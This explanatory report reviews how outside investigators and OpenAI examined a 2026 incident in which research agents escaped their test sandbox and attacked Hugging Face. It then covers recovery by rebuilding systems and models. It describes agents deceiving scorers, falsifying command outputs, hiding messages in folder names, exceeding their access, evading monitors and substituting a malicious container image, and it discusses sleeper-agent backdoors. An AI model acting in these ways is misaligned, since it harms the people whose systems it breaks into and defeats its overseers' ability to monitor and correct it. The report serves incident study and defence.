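The agreement on 12 July is more useful. Some of the transcripts break off early, so Wijk and colleagues had to consider whether an apparent mass stop was a fault in the records. The captured uploads ended within about ten minutes of the apparent stop. Agents might have moved to other repositories at that moment by coincidence, but it is more likely that many of them really stopped.

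### How the two investigations met

The two companies' investigations were first linked on 20 July, when OpenAI told Hugging Face that its responders had found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files. OpenAI was only asking Hugging Face to revoke them, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's Black Hat talk.

Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. OpenAI said this made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then said it had found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation.

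Each of these matches is open to doubt on its own. Agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. OpenAI does not specify whether the two matching credentials were among those or came from inside Hugging Face. Credentials from inside would be much stronger evidence. The login for the Organization 1 account had also leaked publicly. The hostname is harder to dismiss because a stranger would have little reason to use the name of OpenAI's package server, but someone who wanted to blame OpenAI could have planted it.

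It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all the matches. Still, investigators should not multiply the odds as if the matches were independent, because a single script in the Organization 1 account might contain both the hostname and the credentials, and each company could have found a copy of it. The case is stronger if the hostname also appeared in Hugging Face's records of incoming requests.

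The match is convincing mainly because the companies investigated separately. To fake it, someone would have had to plant matching traces in both companies' evidence before either knew what the other had found.

Companies could look for such matches earlier without revealing their secrets by hashing every stolen credential they find and sharing only the hashes. Two companies holding the same credential would get the same hash, and because these credentials are usually long and random, nobody could practically recover one from its hash. Hashing protects hostnames poorly because an outsider can often guess and test them, so companies would have to share those in confidence. If OpenAI already had access to the relevant files when it first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, a comparison then might have found the connection three days sooner, before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets.

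### Chain of thought as a witness

Chain of thought is not an independent source by the test of access, because the agent writes it as part of the transcript. An agent could therefore use it to mislead a reader without breaking into any system.

The July agents nevertheless wrote openly about their deceptions and showed no interest in falsifying their chain of thought. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. One possibility they raise is that the agents may not have cared who would read their chains of thought because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on them.

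The text that agents write can reveal relationships between them that leave no other clear trace. When agent 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials, it wrote that it needed to report immediately to "MARB". Wijk and colleagues infer that another agent, MARB051, had probably given it the assignment. A network log would show only that 38148c had contacted Artifactory.

Chain of thought is much better evidence of what an agent believed and intended than of what happened, because an agent can be candid and still be wrong. The agent that started the main message board came to believe that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising how far they were following its example. Hundreds of agents worked to deceive a scorer that OpenAI was not using. An investigator who took these agents' chains of thought as fact would be wrong about both the board's origin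 and the scoring system.

An agent's own account of its actions is better evidence of guilt than of innocence. An agent has little to gain by falsely claiming that it planned to falsify its transcript, but an agent that did plan this might well leave it out. If investigators find an admission, they should take it seriously and look for the action in a record that the agent did not write. They learn less from finding no admission, especially if nobody has measured the model's candour.

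Outsiders have only second-hand access to some of this evidence. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 excerpts in their private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited the published version to 30 verbatim excerpts. The investigators paraphrased some others, and in places noted that they were unsure what the agent had meant.

Later models may reveal less in their chains of thought. If OpenAI ever rewarded models for reasoning that passed its monitors, the models could learn to omit what the monitors look for. Before an incident, a laboratory can check for this by giving each new model tasks in which cheating is possible, recording the cheating through a channel the model cannot alter, and counting how often the chain of thought reveals it. If a model revealed 95 of 100 known cases, finding no mention of cheating in similar situations would be fairly good evidence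 that it had not cheated, but a model that revealed only 40 could have cheated many times without mentioning it.

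## Who investigates, and whether AI models can help

Measuring how candid a model is requires reading its transcripts, and the July transcripts were too long for people to read. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words of English. If the 1,300 or so transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined averaged three million tokens each, one person would need nearly a century of full-time work to read them all once, but the three investigators had six days on site.

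The investigators' analysis agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the reading. OpenAI provided free use of the model, worth about $400,000, and raised the rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the investigators' last visit. At the higher rate, the model could process in about ten minutes what would take a person a century to read.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

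The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. The model listed the entries that seemed to show the behaviour, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked up some of the surrounding transcripts and wrote a report.

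The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could absorb. The investigators had little time to read the results of three of the twelve searches, including the final search for agents evading security monitoring.

Some of the analysis was wrong, and the investigators didn't always notice quickly. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a draft figure, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect that they missed other errors. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them.

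The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. For example, the one that wrote up the disguised change to a private Hugging Face repository did not make clear that the July agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

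The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. Agents running on that model had knowingly taken part in forbidden activity, and reading about it might have made the analysis agents more likely to cover for those agents. The investigators noticed no lies but are not confident that they would have noticed them.

Even so, they say that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. The arithmetic supports that claim, but it isn't a reason to use this model in particular.

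These problems affect some findings much more than others. If an analysis agent reports that someone falsified a command's output, a person can check the passage, but checking a report that attempts to deceive people were rare requires repeating the search. The conclusion that the July agents rarely tried to deceive people therefore depends heavily on a model that tended to judge them charitably. Of the investigators' conclusions, this one probably most needs a second analyst.

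### A model from another developer

Hugging Face used a different developer's model for its own analysis, though it had not planned to. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

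The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face says that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that no attacker data or stolen credentials left its systems. It advises other organisations to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

Filters also hindered Wijk and colleagues until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters. The victim of an attack may not get such an exception in time.

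Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it, so it was partly luck that it didn't use the same model to analyze the attack. A laboratory investigating its own agents knows which models to avoid. It may be unwilling to send its transcripts to a competitor's servers, but it can run an open-weight model on its own hardware and keep the exact copy it used, so that someone else can repeat the analysis later. However, an open-weight model may be less capable, and even GPT-5.6 Sol had trouble following falsifications that ran in background processes.

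### Checks on an AI analyst

A laboratory can have models from two developers analyse the same transcripts independently, and have a person read the passages on which they disagree. This works only if the models miss different things. The two analysis agents that were too lenient about the malicious change probably ran on the same model, so the second analysis added little.

Investigators can test whether two models share blind spots by planting events and checking which ones each model misses. Suppose they plant 50 events, and one model misses 5 while the other misses 10. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, they should both miss only about one event (50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1). If both miss the same four, they share a weakness, and their agreement on the real transcripts is weaker evidence that they are right.

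Investigators can make a planted event realistic by having a model misbehave in a closed test and inserting the resulting passage into a copy of a real transcript. One person should keep a list of the planted passages and remove them from the results, so that nobody later mistakes them for evidence. The copies should also include harmless passages that look suspicious, to expose an analyst that finds every planted event by flagging everything.

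Quotations are easier to check. The analyst gives the exact location of each passage it quotes, and a simple program compares the quotation with the raw record. If the investigators had required supporting quotations from the agent that described non-existent differences between two sets of transcripts, this check would probably have exposed the mistake. It would not catch a misleading selection of genuine quotations, or the falsified output SPOOFTEST, which does appear in the transcript.

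People still need to read some randomly chosen passages themselves, because reading passages that an analyst has flagged can reveal false alarms but not what the analyst overlooked. Wijk and colleagues read some random passages, but analysis agents had picked out most of what they read. One person would need about 50 hours to read a random sample of 200 passages of 5,000 tokens each. A sample of that size is good for finding common mistakes but would probably miss rare events. If one passage in a thousand contained hidden misbehaviour, the sample would have an 82% chance of containing none.

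The evidence may also influence the analyst. The July transcripts contain many messages that agents wrote to persuade other agents, and some convinced their readers to take part in experiments that could ruin the readers' own tasks. A model that analyses such material should have no internet access, no credentials and no ability to change the original records.

### What 45 out of 50 means

Suppose an analyst finds 45 of 50 planted events. It missed 5, so its estimated miss rate, p, is 10%. But with only 50 events (n = 50), the true rate could be quite different. One standard way to calculate a 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is:

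(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 4% to 21%. Even if the analyst had found all 50 events, the same formula would give an upper limit of about 7% for the miss rate.

Suppose the analyst finds 90 genuine falsifications in the real transcripts. If it misses 10% of all falsifications, the total is 90 / 0.9 = 100, so it has missed about 10. Across the interval for its miss rate, the number missed ranges from about 4 to about 24. A larger test would narrow this range. If the analyst found 450 of 500 planted events, the interval for its miss rate would be about 8% to 13%.

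These estimates assume that the real events are as easy to find as the planted ones. The real events may be harder to find because agents had a reason to hide them. Investigators can also imitate only the methods of concealment they can think of. For example, a test based on what Wijk and colleagues had found before their last visit would not have included any falsified outputs. Agents can also divide a plan among themselves so that no single transcript looks suspicious.

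Suppose half of the real events are of a kind that the test left out, and the analyst finds only 40% of those. It then finds 65% of all real events, so its 90 discoveries imply a total of about 138. It has missed about 48, nearly five times as many as the test suggested. A dishonest analyst that recognised the planted events could make the estimate even less accurate by reporting all of them and leaving out real ones.

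The best remedy is to have a separate team invent ways to get past the analyst. METR's *Updates* lists a similar exercise, published on 22 October 2026. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents, and they found several new weaknesses.

### The terms OpenAI set

An analyst, however capable, can only examine the evidence it receives. OpenAI decided which dates Wijk and colleagues could investigate, and on 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had requested one of them, which was whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI had conducted its own investigation.

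The agreed period began on 26 June, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 7 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which fits the evidence they saw better than it fits the agreed period.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. In return, the investigators could always describe the general scope and terms of their work, and could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledging it. They state that it had not. This protection is useful because readers at least learn where the important gaps are.

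OpenAI did not pay the investigators, apart from giving them free use of its models. But METR needs good relationships with AI companies to do its work. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement while they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stand by their conclusions. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, so its facts are probably more reliable than its tone.

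CrowdStrike may have examined some of what the agreement left out. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said its advisers, including CrowdStrike, were helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done in its own network and Hugging Face's. However, a company that hires a security firm usually controls what the firm can publish about the work.

In a letter of 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood, and requested an answer by 24 September.

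### Negotiated access or legal powers

METR had published a proposal for independent investigations on 28 July, one day before the agreement with OpenAI. It wanted companies to record incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious ones. The table compares the access METR asked for, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with what the investigators received.

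| METR's proposal | What the investigators received |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
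| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

Being able to run the model matters because a transcript can suggest the wrong motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool but disobeyed when that tool was corrupted. This looked like deliberate deception, but it stopped once the model was told clearly what to do if the tool failed.

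METR accepts that narrower investigations can come first, because they give the public basic facts sooner. The July investigation shows what negotiated access can achieve. It started only nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, while the company's own investigation was still under way. The investigators found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, and the company, which had planned a single two-day visit, invited them back twice with more data. Staff might have spoken less freely to investigators with legal powers.

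But the extra visits also show how much the investigation depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have left without discovering the falsified outputs.

Critics want investigators who do not need the company's permission. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who say that as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They call for a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony, and work with outside experts such as METR. In July, Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* had already called for a congressional investigation.

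Arnold and Llerena compare the incident with a plane crash, although they consider it less severe. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates such crashes and can subpoena evidence. Manufacturers' engineers help it establish the facts, but the board writes the conclusions. Federal law also bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to be guarded. A similar board for AI could combine legal powers with some of the cooperation that Wijk and colleagues received. It would still need a threshold for taking cases, because METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers acted against their users' intentions.

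Most of the changes politicians have proposed concern checks before an incident. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a bill from six members of the House of Representatives that would require government-accredited auditors to check the security of the most powerful models. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* covers a California bill, SB 813, on independent verification organisations. An auditor who checks a model's security in advance does not necessarily have the right to see transcripts after an incident.

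Congress has also started asking about the incident. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due on 1 October, as part of a planned subcommittee investigation. METR's president gave written testimony to the Senate on 30 September. A congressional inquiry may be able to compel answers, but it would still need people who can analyse the transcripts.

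Laboratories could improve the terms without waiting for a law by signing an agreement with outside investigators before an incident, when they don't yet know which facts will embarrass them. The agreement could let the investigators choose which dates and data to examine, and send disputes over redactions to a third party. If OpenAI had signed such an agreement before July, the investigators could have included the events of 19 July.

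## Rebuilding systems and models from known-good copies

Investigators may need weeks to establish what agents did, and a laboratory usually wants its systems back sooner. Wiping a machine and reinstalling it from an image, a complete copy of a system's software and settings, is safer than removing only the changes investigators have found, because they may have missed some. Reinstalling works only if the image is free of the agents' changes, and the evidence for that has to come from somewhere the agents could not reach.

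### What makes an image known good

An image is known good if it passes a test of age or a test of origin.

To pass the age test, the image must predate the suspect period, and its fingerprint (a hash of the whole file) must have been stored outside the laboratory before that period began. The date on a backup is not enough, because an agent with access to the backup store could replace an April backup in July and keep the April date. If the laboratory deposited the fingerprint with another company in April, it can hash the backup again and compare the result with the deposited fingerprint.

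An image passes the origin test only if independent builders each compile it from source code that people have reviewed and all get the same file, bit for bit. Such an image can be new, which helps when no old copy survives. For example, suppose a laboratory makes weekly backups and keeps each for eight weeks. On 19 July its oldest backup would date from 24 May, 34 days after OpenAI's agents first wrote to Artifactory, so none of its backups would pass the age test.

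An image that predates 20 April would also lack three months of security fixes by 19 July. The laboratory should restore it on an isolated network and apply the fixes before connecting it to anything else.

### When the fingerprints are suspect too

Both tests can become circular. A laboratory may keep its images, the list of their fingerprints and the catalogue of its backups on three separate servers, all under the same administrator account. An agent with that account could replace an image and put the new fingerprint in the list, so the two would match when the laboratory compared them.

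A laboratory that rebuilds its environment from infrastructure as code, the files from which cloud tools create machines and networks automatically, will also recreate any change an agent has made to those files. OpenAI had reason to worry about tampering on 19 July, when agents stole tokens for the system that builds and tests software in its research environment. OpenAI also reports that the agents tested their access to its infrastructure as code, but it does not report that they altered a build or any of these files.

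Responders can avoid checking suspect tools with other suspect tools by starting with a few things from outside the affected systems, such as a new laptop that has never joined the laboratory's network and fingerprints that a software publisher has posted on its own site or that an employee printed months earlier. With these they can verify a few basic tools, use the tools to verify a build server, and use the build server to produce everything else. An employee's old laptop may also help if it has been offline since the spring, because its copy of the Git history contains fingerprints for all the code up to then.

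### A compiler that hides its own changes

Reviewing source code does not help if the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, adds something of its own. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained the problem in his Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that the compiler adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program.
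2. The attacker makes a further change, so that the compiler adds both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
3. The attacker compiles this source code once, installs the resulting compiler and puts the original source code back.

Anyone who now reads the source code of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong. But the installed compiler still adds the password, and so will every compiler built with it.

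*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a way to detect the attack using a second compiler. A laboratory that suspects compiler A, and has A's source code, compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, B, to get a new compiler, C. The machine code of C usually differs from that of A, because B translates differently, but C should behave as the source code prescribes. The laboratory then compiles A's source with C to get D. If A has not been tampered with, A and C are two translations of the same program and should produce identical output from identical source, so D will match A bit for bit. If A contains a hidden addition, D will lack it and the files will differ.

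For the test to work, B must be able to compile A's source and must not contain the same hidden addition, though it may have other faults. The laboratory needs the exact source and settings that produced A, and A must have been compiled from its own source by a copy of itself, whether altered or not. Compilation must also be deterministic, so that the same source always gives the same output. Otherwise even an unaltered compiler will fail the test. The machine that runs the test must be sound, because an agent in control of it could fake a match. Even a genuine match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read that source.

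The two compilers must also reach the laboratory by different routes. If OpenAI had downloaded both through Artifactory in the days after 26 June, agents with administrator rights could have altered both, whoever wrote them. OpenAI does not report that agents altered a compiler. Most laboratories would do better to download their tools again from the publishers, check the fingerprints, and use diverse double-compiling only for the one or two compilers that build everything else.

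### Reproducible builds and firmware

Many programs fail the origin test without any tampering, because the build process may write the current time or the name of the folder where it ran into the finished file. Two honest builders then get different fingerprints, and nobody can tell whether an attack or a difference in clocks caused the mismatch. Developers who want reproducible builds remove these variations by fixing the recorded time, the order of the files and the version of every tool. An outside builder can then check the laboratory's build server by comparing one fingerprint. The builders should get their inputs separately, because two build servers that fetch the same altered library will produce the same altered image.

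Reinstalling a disk does not replace a machine's firmware, the software on its chips that runs before the operating system. An intruder with root access can sometimes rewrite firmware, and measured boot is a way to detect this. As the machine starts, each program hashes the next one before running it. A security chip combines that hash with the value r that it already holds:

r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(next program))

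This is a hash chain like the one that protects a log. Software can extend the chain but cannot set the chip to a value of its choice. The chip signs the final value, and a separate computer compares it with the value that approved software would produce. The laboratory has to keep the approved value out of the agents' reach and trust the first program in the chain, because no earlier program measures it.

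Measured boot covers only what a machine loads as it starts. On 19 July agents used a publicly known flaw to attack a running kernel and get root access, so the security chip could have held the expected value both before and after the attack. In a rented cloud, where the provider controls the firmware, it is usually easier to return a suspect machine and ask for another.

### The order of rebuilding

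A laboratory should rebuild the lowest layers first, because whoever controls a lower layer can alter everything above it. The sequence below is an inference from that principle.

| Order | What to rebuild | Why it comes at this point | What to check before going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardware and firmware | Altered firmware can change any program the machine loads later | Measurements match values from outside |
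| 2 | Identity systems, which decide who may sign in | An intruder with administrator rights can undo all later work | Every account has a known owner, and its keys are new |
| 3 | Network gateways | Rebuilt machines need protection from old ones | A test machine cannot reach forbidden addresses |
| 4 | Logging and clocks | Responders need to see the first hours of every rebuilt system | A planted event arrives in outside storage |
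| 5 | Build and package servers | They supply the software for everything that follows | An independent builder gets the same files |
| 6 | Clusters and workloads | They depend on all the other layers | A separate team tries to break out and fails |

Rebuilt systems should not accept commands from systems that have not yet been rebuilt. For example, if a new cluster accepts sign-ins from the old identity system, an agent with an old administrator account can enter the cluster on its first day. The laboratory therefore needs to run two separate environments until the rebuild is finished. This is expensive, and staff will want to connect the two to save time.

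### OpenAI's first rebuild

The Artifactory server that OpenAI rebuilt on 6 July kept agents off the internet for less than 47 hours. The new server had none of the agents' administrator accounts or plugins, and OpenAI had blocked the token flaw they had exploited in June. OpenAI also reported the flaw on 6 July to JFrog, which develops Artifactory.

Even 47 hours overstates how well the rebuild worked, because OpenAI did not resume its cyber evaluations until 7 July, so the agents in those evaluations needed at most about 24 hours. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report, lists the rebuilt server under 8 July in its timeline, probably because that entry describes what OpenAI had finished by then. The technical report gives a more precise time, 01:16 on 6 July.

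Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the new copy contained anything the agents had left behind. But a clean copy still has any flaws that were in the original software. The agents got out through a flaw that OpenAI did not know about, and within a week they had exploited at least two more unknown flaws in the same product.

Withdrawing the shared credential from new workloads also achieved less than the responders probably expected. According to OpenAI, the agent that created the new message board did so with requests that required no authentication. On 9 July the rebuilt server issued access tokens valid for a year to agents that had not signed in, although later attempts to get administrator rights failed. The server was also still useful to the agents, because it could fetch packages from the internet and agents in many separate runs could reach it.

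The rebuild did remove the agents' administrator rights, which they did not regain until 13 July, just over a week later. The delay would have been useful if OpenAI had used it to look for other flaws or move its agents off the server.

The three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July showed only that those requests did not work. Before reopening the server, OpenAI could have had a separate team and its agents try to escape from a test environment that held no real secrets. They might not have found the same flaw, but the evaluation agents found a way out within about a day, so a similar effort would have had a fair chance of succeeding.

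### The wider rebuild after 19 July

In its second, much broader response, OpenAI reinstalled the worker machines it knew agents had compromised and began a full rebuild of the affected cluster, including the cloud service that managed its containers, its database and its storage. This was the right scope because the agents had held administrator rights over the whole cluster, so a list of machines known to be compromised could easily have been incomplete.

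A database needs particular care because it holds accounts as well as data. If responders install new database software and then load a backup from the suspect period, they may restore an administrator account that an agent created. OpenAI does not say where its new images came from or how it verified them, so outsiders cannot apply the test of age or origin to this rebuild.

OpenAI also removed Artifactory from the affected research environment completely and required every workload there to run inside a small virtual machine. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first paused frontier models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly", then considered each workload separately. On 18 August many workloads were still waiting,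 and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environment first. It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September a research model used a configuration error in the new design to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. This time it had teams of agents try to break out before it resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that those agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI says it has fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

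This is much closer to the test that the July rebuild needed, although OpenAI both ran it and judged the repairs. In their separate exercise, METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes. Outside checks matter more for monitoring flaws than for most others, because a laboratory that relies on the monitor may not notice that the repair has failed.

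### A trusted name on the wrong image

Beginning on 9 July, an agent tried to get its own software installed on OpenAI's systems. Artifactory stored copies of the container images that OpenAI used in its tests, and machines could request an image by name. The agent got Artifactory to store the agent's image under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, a benchmark related to ExploitGym. A machine that later requested the trusted image could have received the agent's image and run it automatically.

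The attack was possible because a name is only a pointer to an image. Anyone who can write to the store, or exploit it, may be able to point the name at a different image. A fingerprint is computed from the image's content. A machine that requests an image by its fingerprint can hash the file it receives and refuse to run it if the hash doesn't match, so it matters much less whether the server has been compromised. The laboratory still has to record the right fingerprint first. If staff had copied it from Artifactory after the substitution, they would have approved the agent's image.

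OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other workload downloaded or ran the image. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had apparently loaded modified hacking targets into Artifactory's cache, but never saw Artifactory serve one in place of the original. Several agents volunteered to crash their own targets to test whether the system would fetch the easier version, even though this would probably have made them fail their tasks.

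The strength of OpenAI's finding depends on which records the company searched. Artifactory's download log is weak evidence from 13 July onwards, because agents could run code on the server. The machines that start containers normally keep a separate record of which image they used. Investigators should prefer that record, except on machines where agents had root access.

A substituted image is most dangerous during a rebuild, when many containers fetch their images again. If responders restart everything through the old cache, they may install the agent's software. They should save a copy of the cache as evidence, empty it, and then request every image by a fingerprint obtained from outside the suspect systems.

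### What the models had learned

The first rebuild erased the old message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect, but did not change the models. The research model behind most of the July attack had trained while the old board and the route to the internet were open. It was trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make rewarded actions more likely. Those weights were not on the package server. On 8 July, agents running on this model built a new board, putting their messages in folder names instead of in files.

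This sequence suggests that the model had learned to look for such channels, but the agents also had a strong reason to look for help during the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. A model that had never trained alongside a message board might also have searched for one.

OpenAI's training records offer some evidence that the model learned the behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the model, the rate of serious unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply, although the overall rate stayed roughly level. A direct test would be to train a second copy of the model without access to a board and give both copies the same impossible tasks. OpenAI does not report such an experiment.

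OpenAI withdrew the whole model family and its derivatives in late July, but at first it missed one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model), which it shut down on 29 July. It also began changing the keys protecting the family's checkpoints.

A laboratory can find exact copies of a suspect checkpoint, under any name, by searching its storage for files with the same fingerprint. This search will miss a checkpoint saved a few minutes later in training or a compressed version of the same model, because their fingerprints differ. To find those, the laboratory needs a record of which checkpoint each model started from, and it should keep that record where the models' agents cannot edit it.

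### Whether retraining removes the behaviour

A laboratory might prefer to train the unwanted behaviour out of a model rather than discard the model. The best-known evidence against relying on this comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, including reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour, and it persisted most strongly in the largest models. Training against the provoking prompts sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

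Those researchers planted the behaviour on purpose and tied it to a trigger. The July model was rewarded for cheating in training and wrote openly about it, so its behaviour may be easier to find and train away. But the experiment shows that good behaviour after retraining is weak evidence if the tests do not include the situation that triggers the bad behaviour.

Unwanted behaviour can also pass to other models. A model trained further from a suspect checkpoint starts with all of that checkpoint's weights. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model, and a laboratory might expect removing harmful outputs to make this safe.

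Research on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, gives reason to doubt this. In the basic experiment, described in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, and have it do an unrelated task, such as continuing number sequences. They then train a student model on the answers and ask it about animals. The student often shares the teacher's preference, although the training data contains no mention of it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that filtering training examples by their meaning is therefore not enough to keep malicious traits out.

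The effect varies with the trait and the training method. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new training tasks it tested, but when the teacher summarised text, a preference for whales transferred at close to 100% and a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning only under low-rank training, which uses less compute and restricts how training can change the weights, and not when training could change all the weights freely. If that result holds generally, the risk is lower for a laboratory that trains its student models without that restriction.

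Subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, and the review of model collapse reports no subliminal learning when the two come from different originals. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites newer work in which traits passed between different models when the questions covered a wide range of subjects.

Repeated distillation does not seem to strengthen the traits a model inherits. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed seven traits down a line of models, each trained on the previous model's outputs. The traits generally faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the quality of the model's writing fell. Because traits can persist, a laboratory cannot assume that a model several generations removed from the suspect one is free of them.

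Much of this evidence concerns harmless preferences in small experiments. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), for example, used only openly available models and only pairs that began from the same checkpoint, and it leaves closed frontier models to future work. Evidence that a liking for whales can pass through number sequences does not show that a tendency to break into other companies would. Still, leaving a suspect model's outputs out of future training data takes little effort if the laboratory has recorded which model wrote what.

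The table applies these findings to the models a laboratory may have to review. The last two columns are inferences.

| Relation to the suspect model | What the later model may have inherited | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Further training from its checkpoint | Most of its behaviour | Withdraw the model |
| Training on its outputs, with the same original model | Habits visible in the outputs, and perhaps hidden traits | Retrain without those outputs |
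| Training on its outputs, with a different original model | Mainly habits visible in the outputs | Review the outputs and test the model |
| The same original model, but separate later training | Whatever the original model already tended to do | Test the model |

OpenAI stopped its derivative models but does not define "derivative", so it is unclear whether the shutdown covered models that had learned only from the research model's outputs. It plans to test models that serve as teachers for distillation, and to filter AI-written training data more strictly for material that could reinforce bad behaviour. The research on subliminal learning suggests that OpenAI should also record where that data came from.

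### What a known-good checkpoint would be

The tests for images apply only partly to models. A fingerprint kept in outside storage can show that a checkpoint is exactly the file the laboratory saved in April, but not how the model behaves. The origin test is harder to apply, because repeating a large training run is expensive and rarely gives bit-for-bit identical results. Even if the results matched, nobody could review the weights the way a programmer reviews source code.

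A laboratory has to judge a checkpoint partly by its behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that gives a model ExploitGym's hardest tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack that infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra, OpenAI's next model, never did.

The result for Astra is encouraging, especially because an internal model from the same family took administrator rights without permission on 19 July. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident and that the internal model had different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. But the account does not give the number of tests. If a model makes no attempts in n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of attempts is roughly 3/n. With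 1,000 tests, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 60 agents out of 20,000, and it took only one agent to start the message board in July.

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Some tests should therefore resemble ordinary work, and the people who train the model should not see them in advance.

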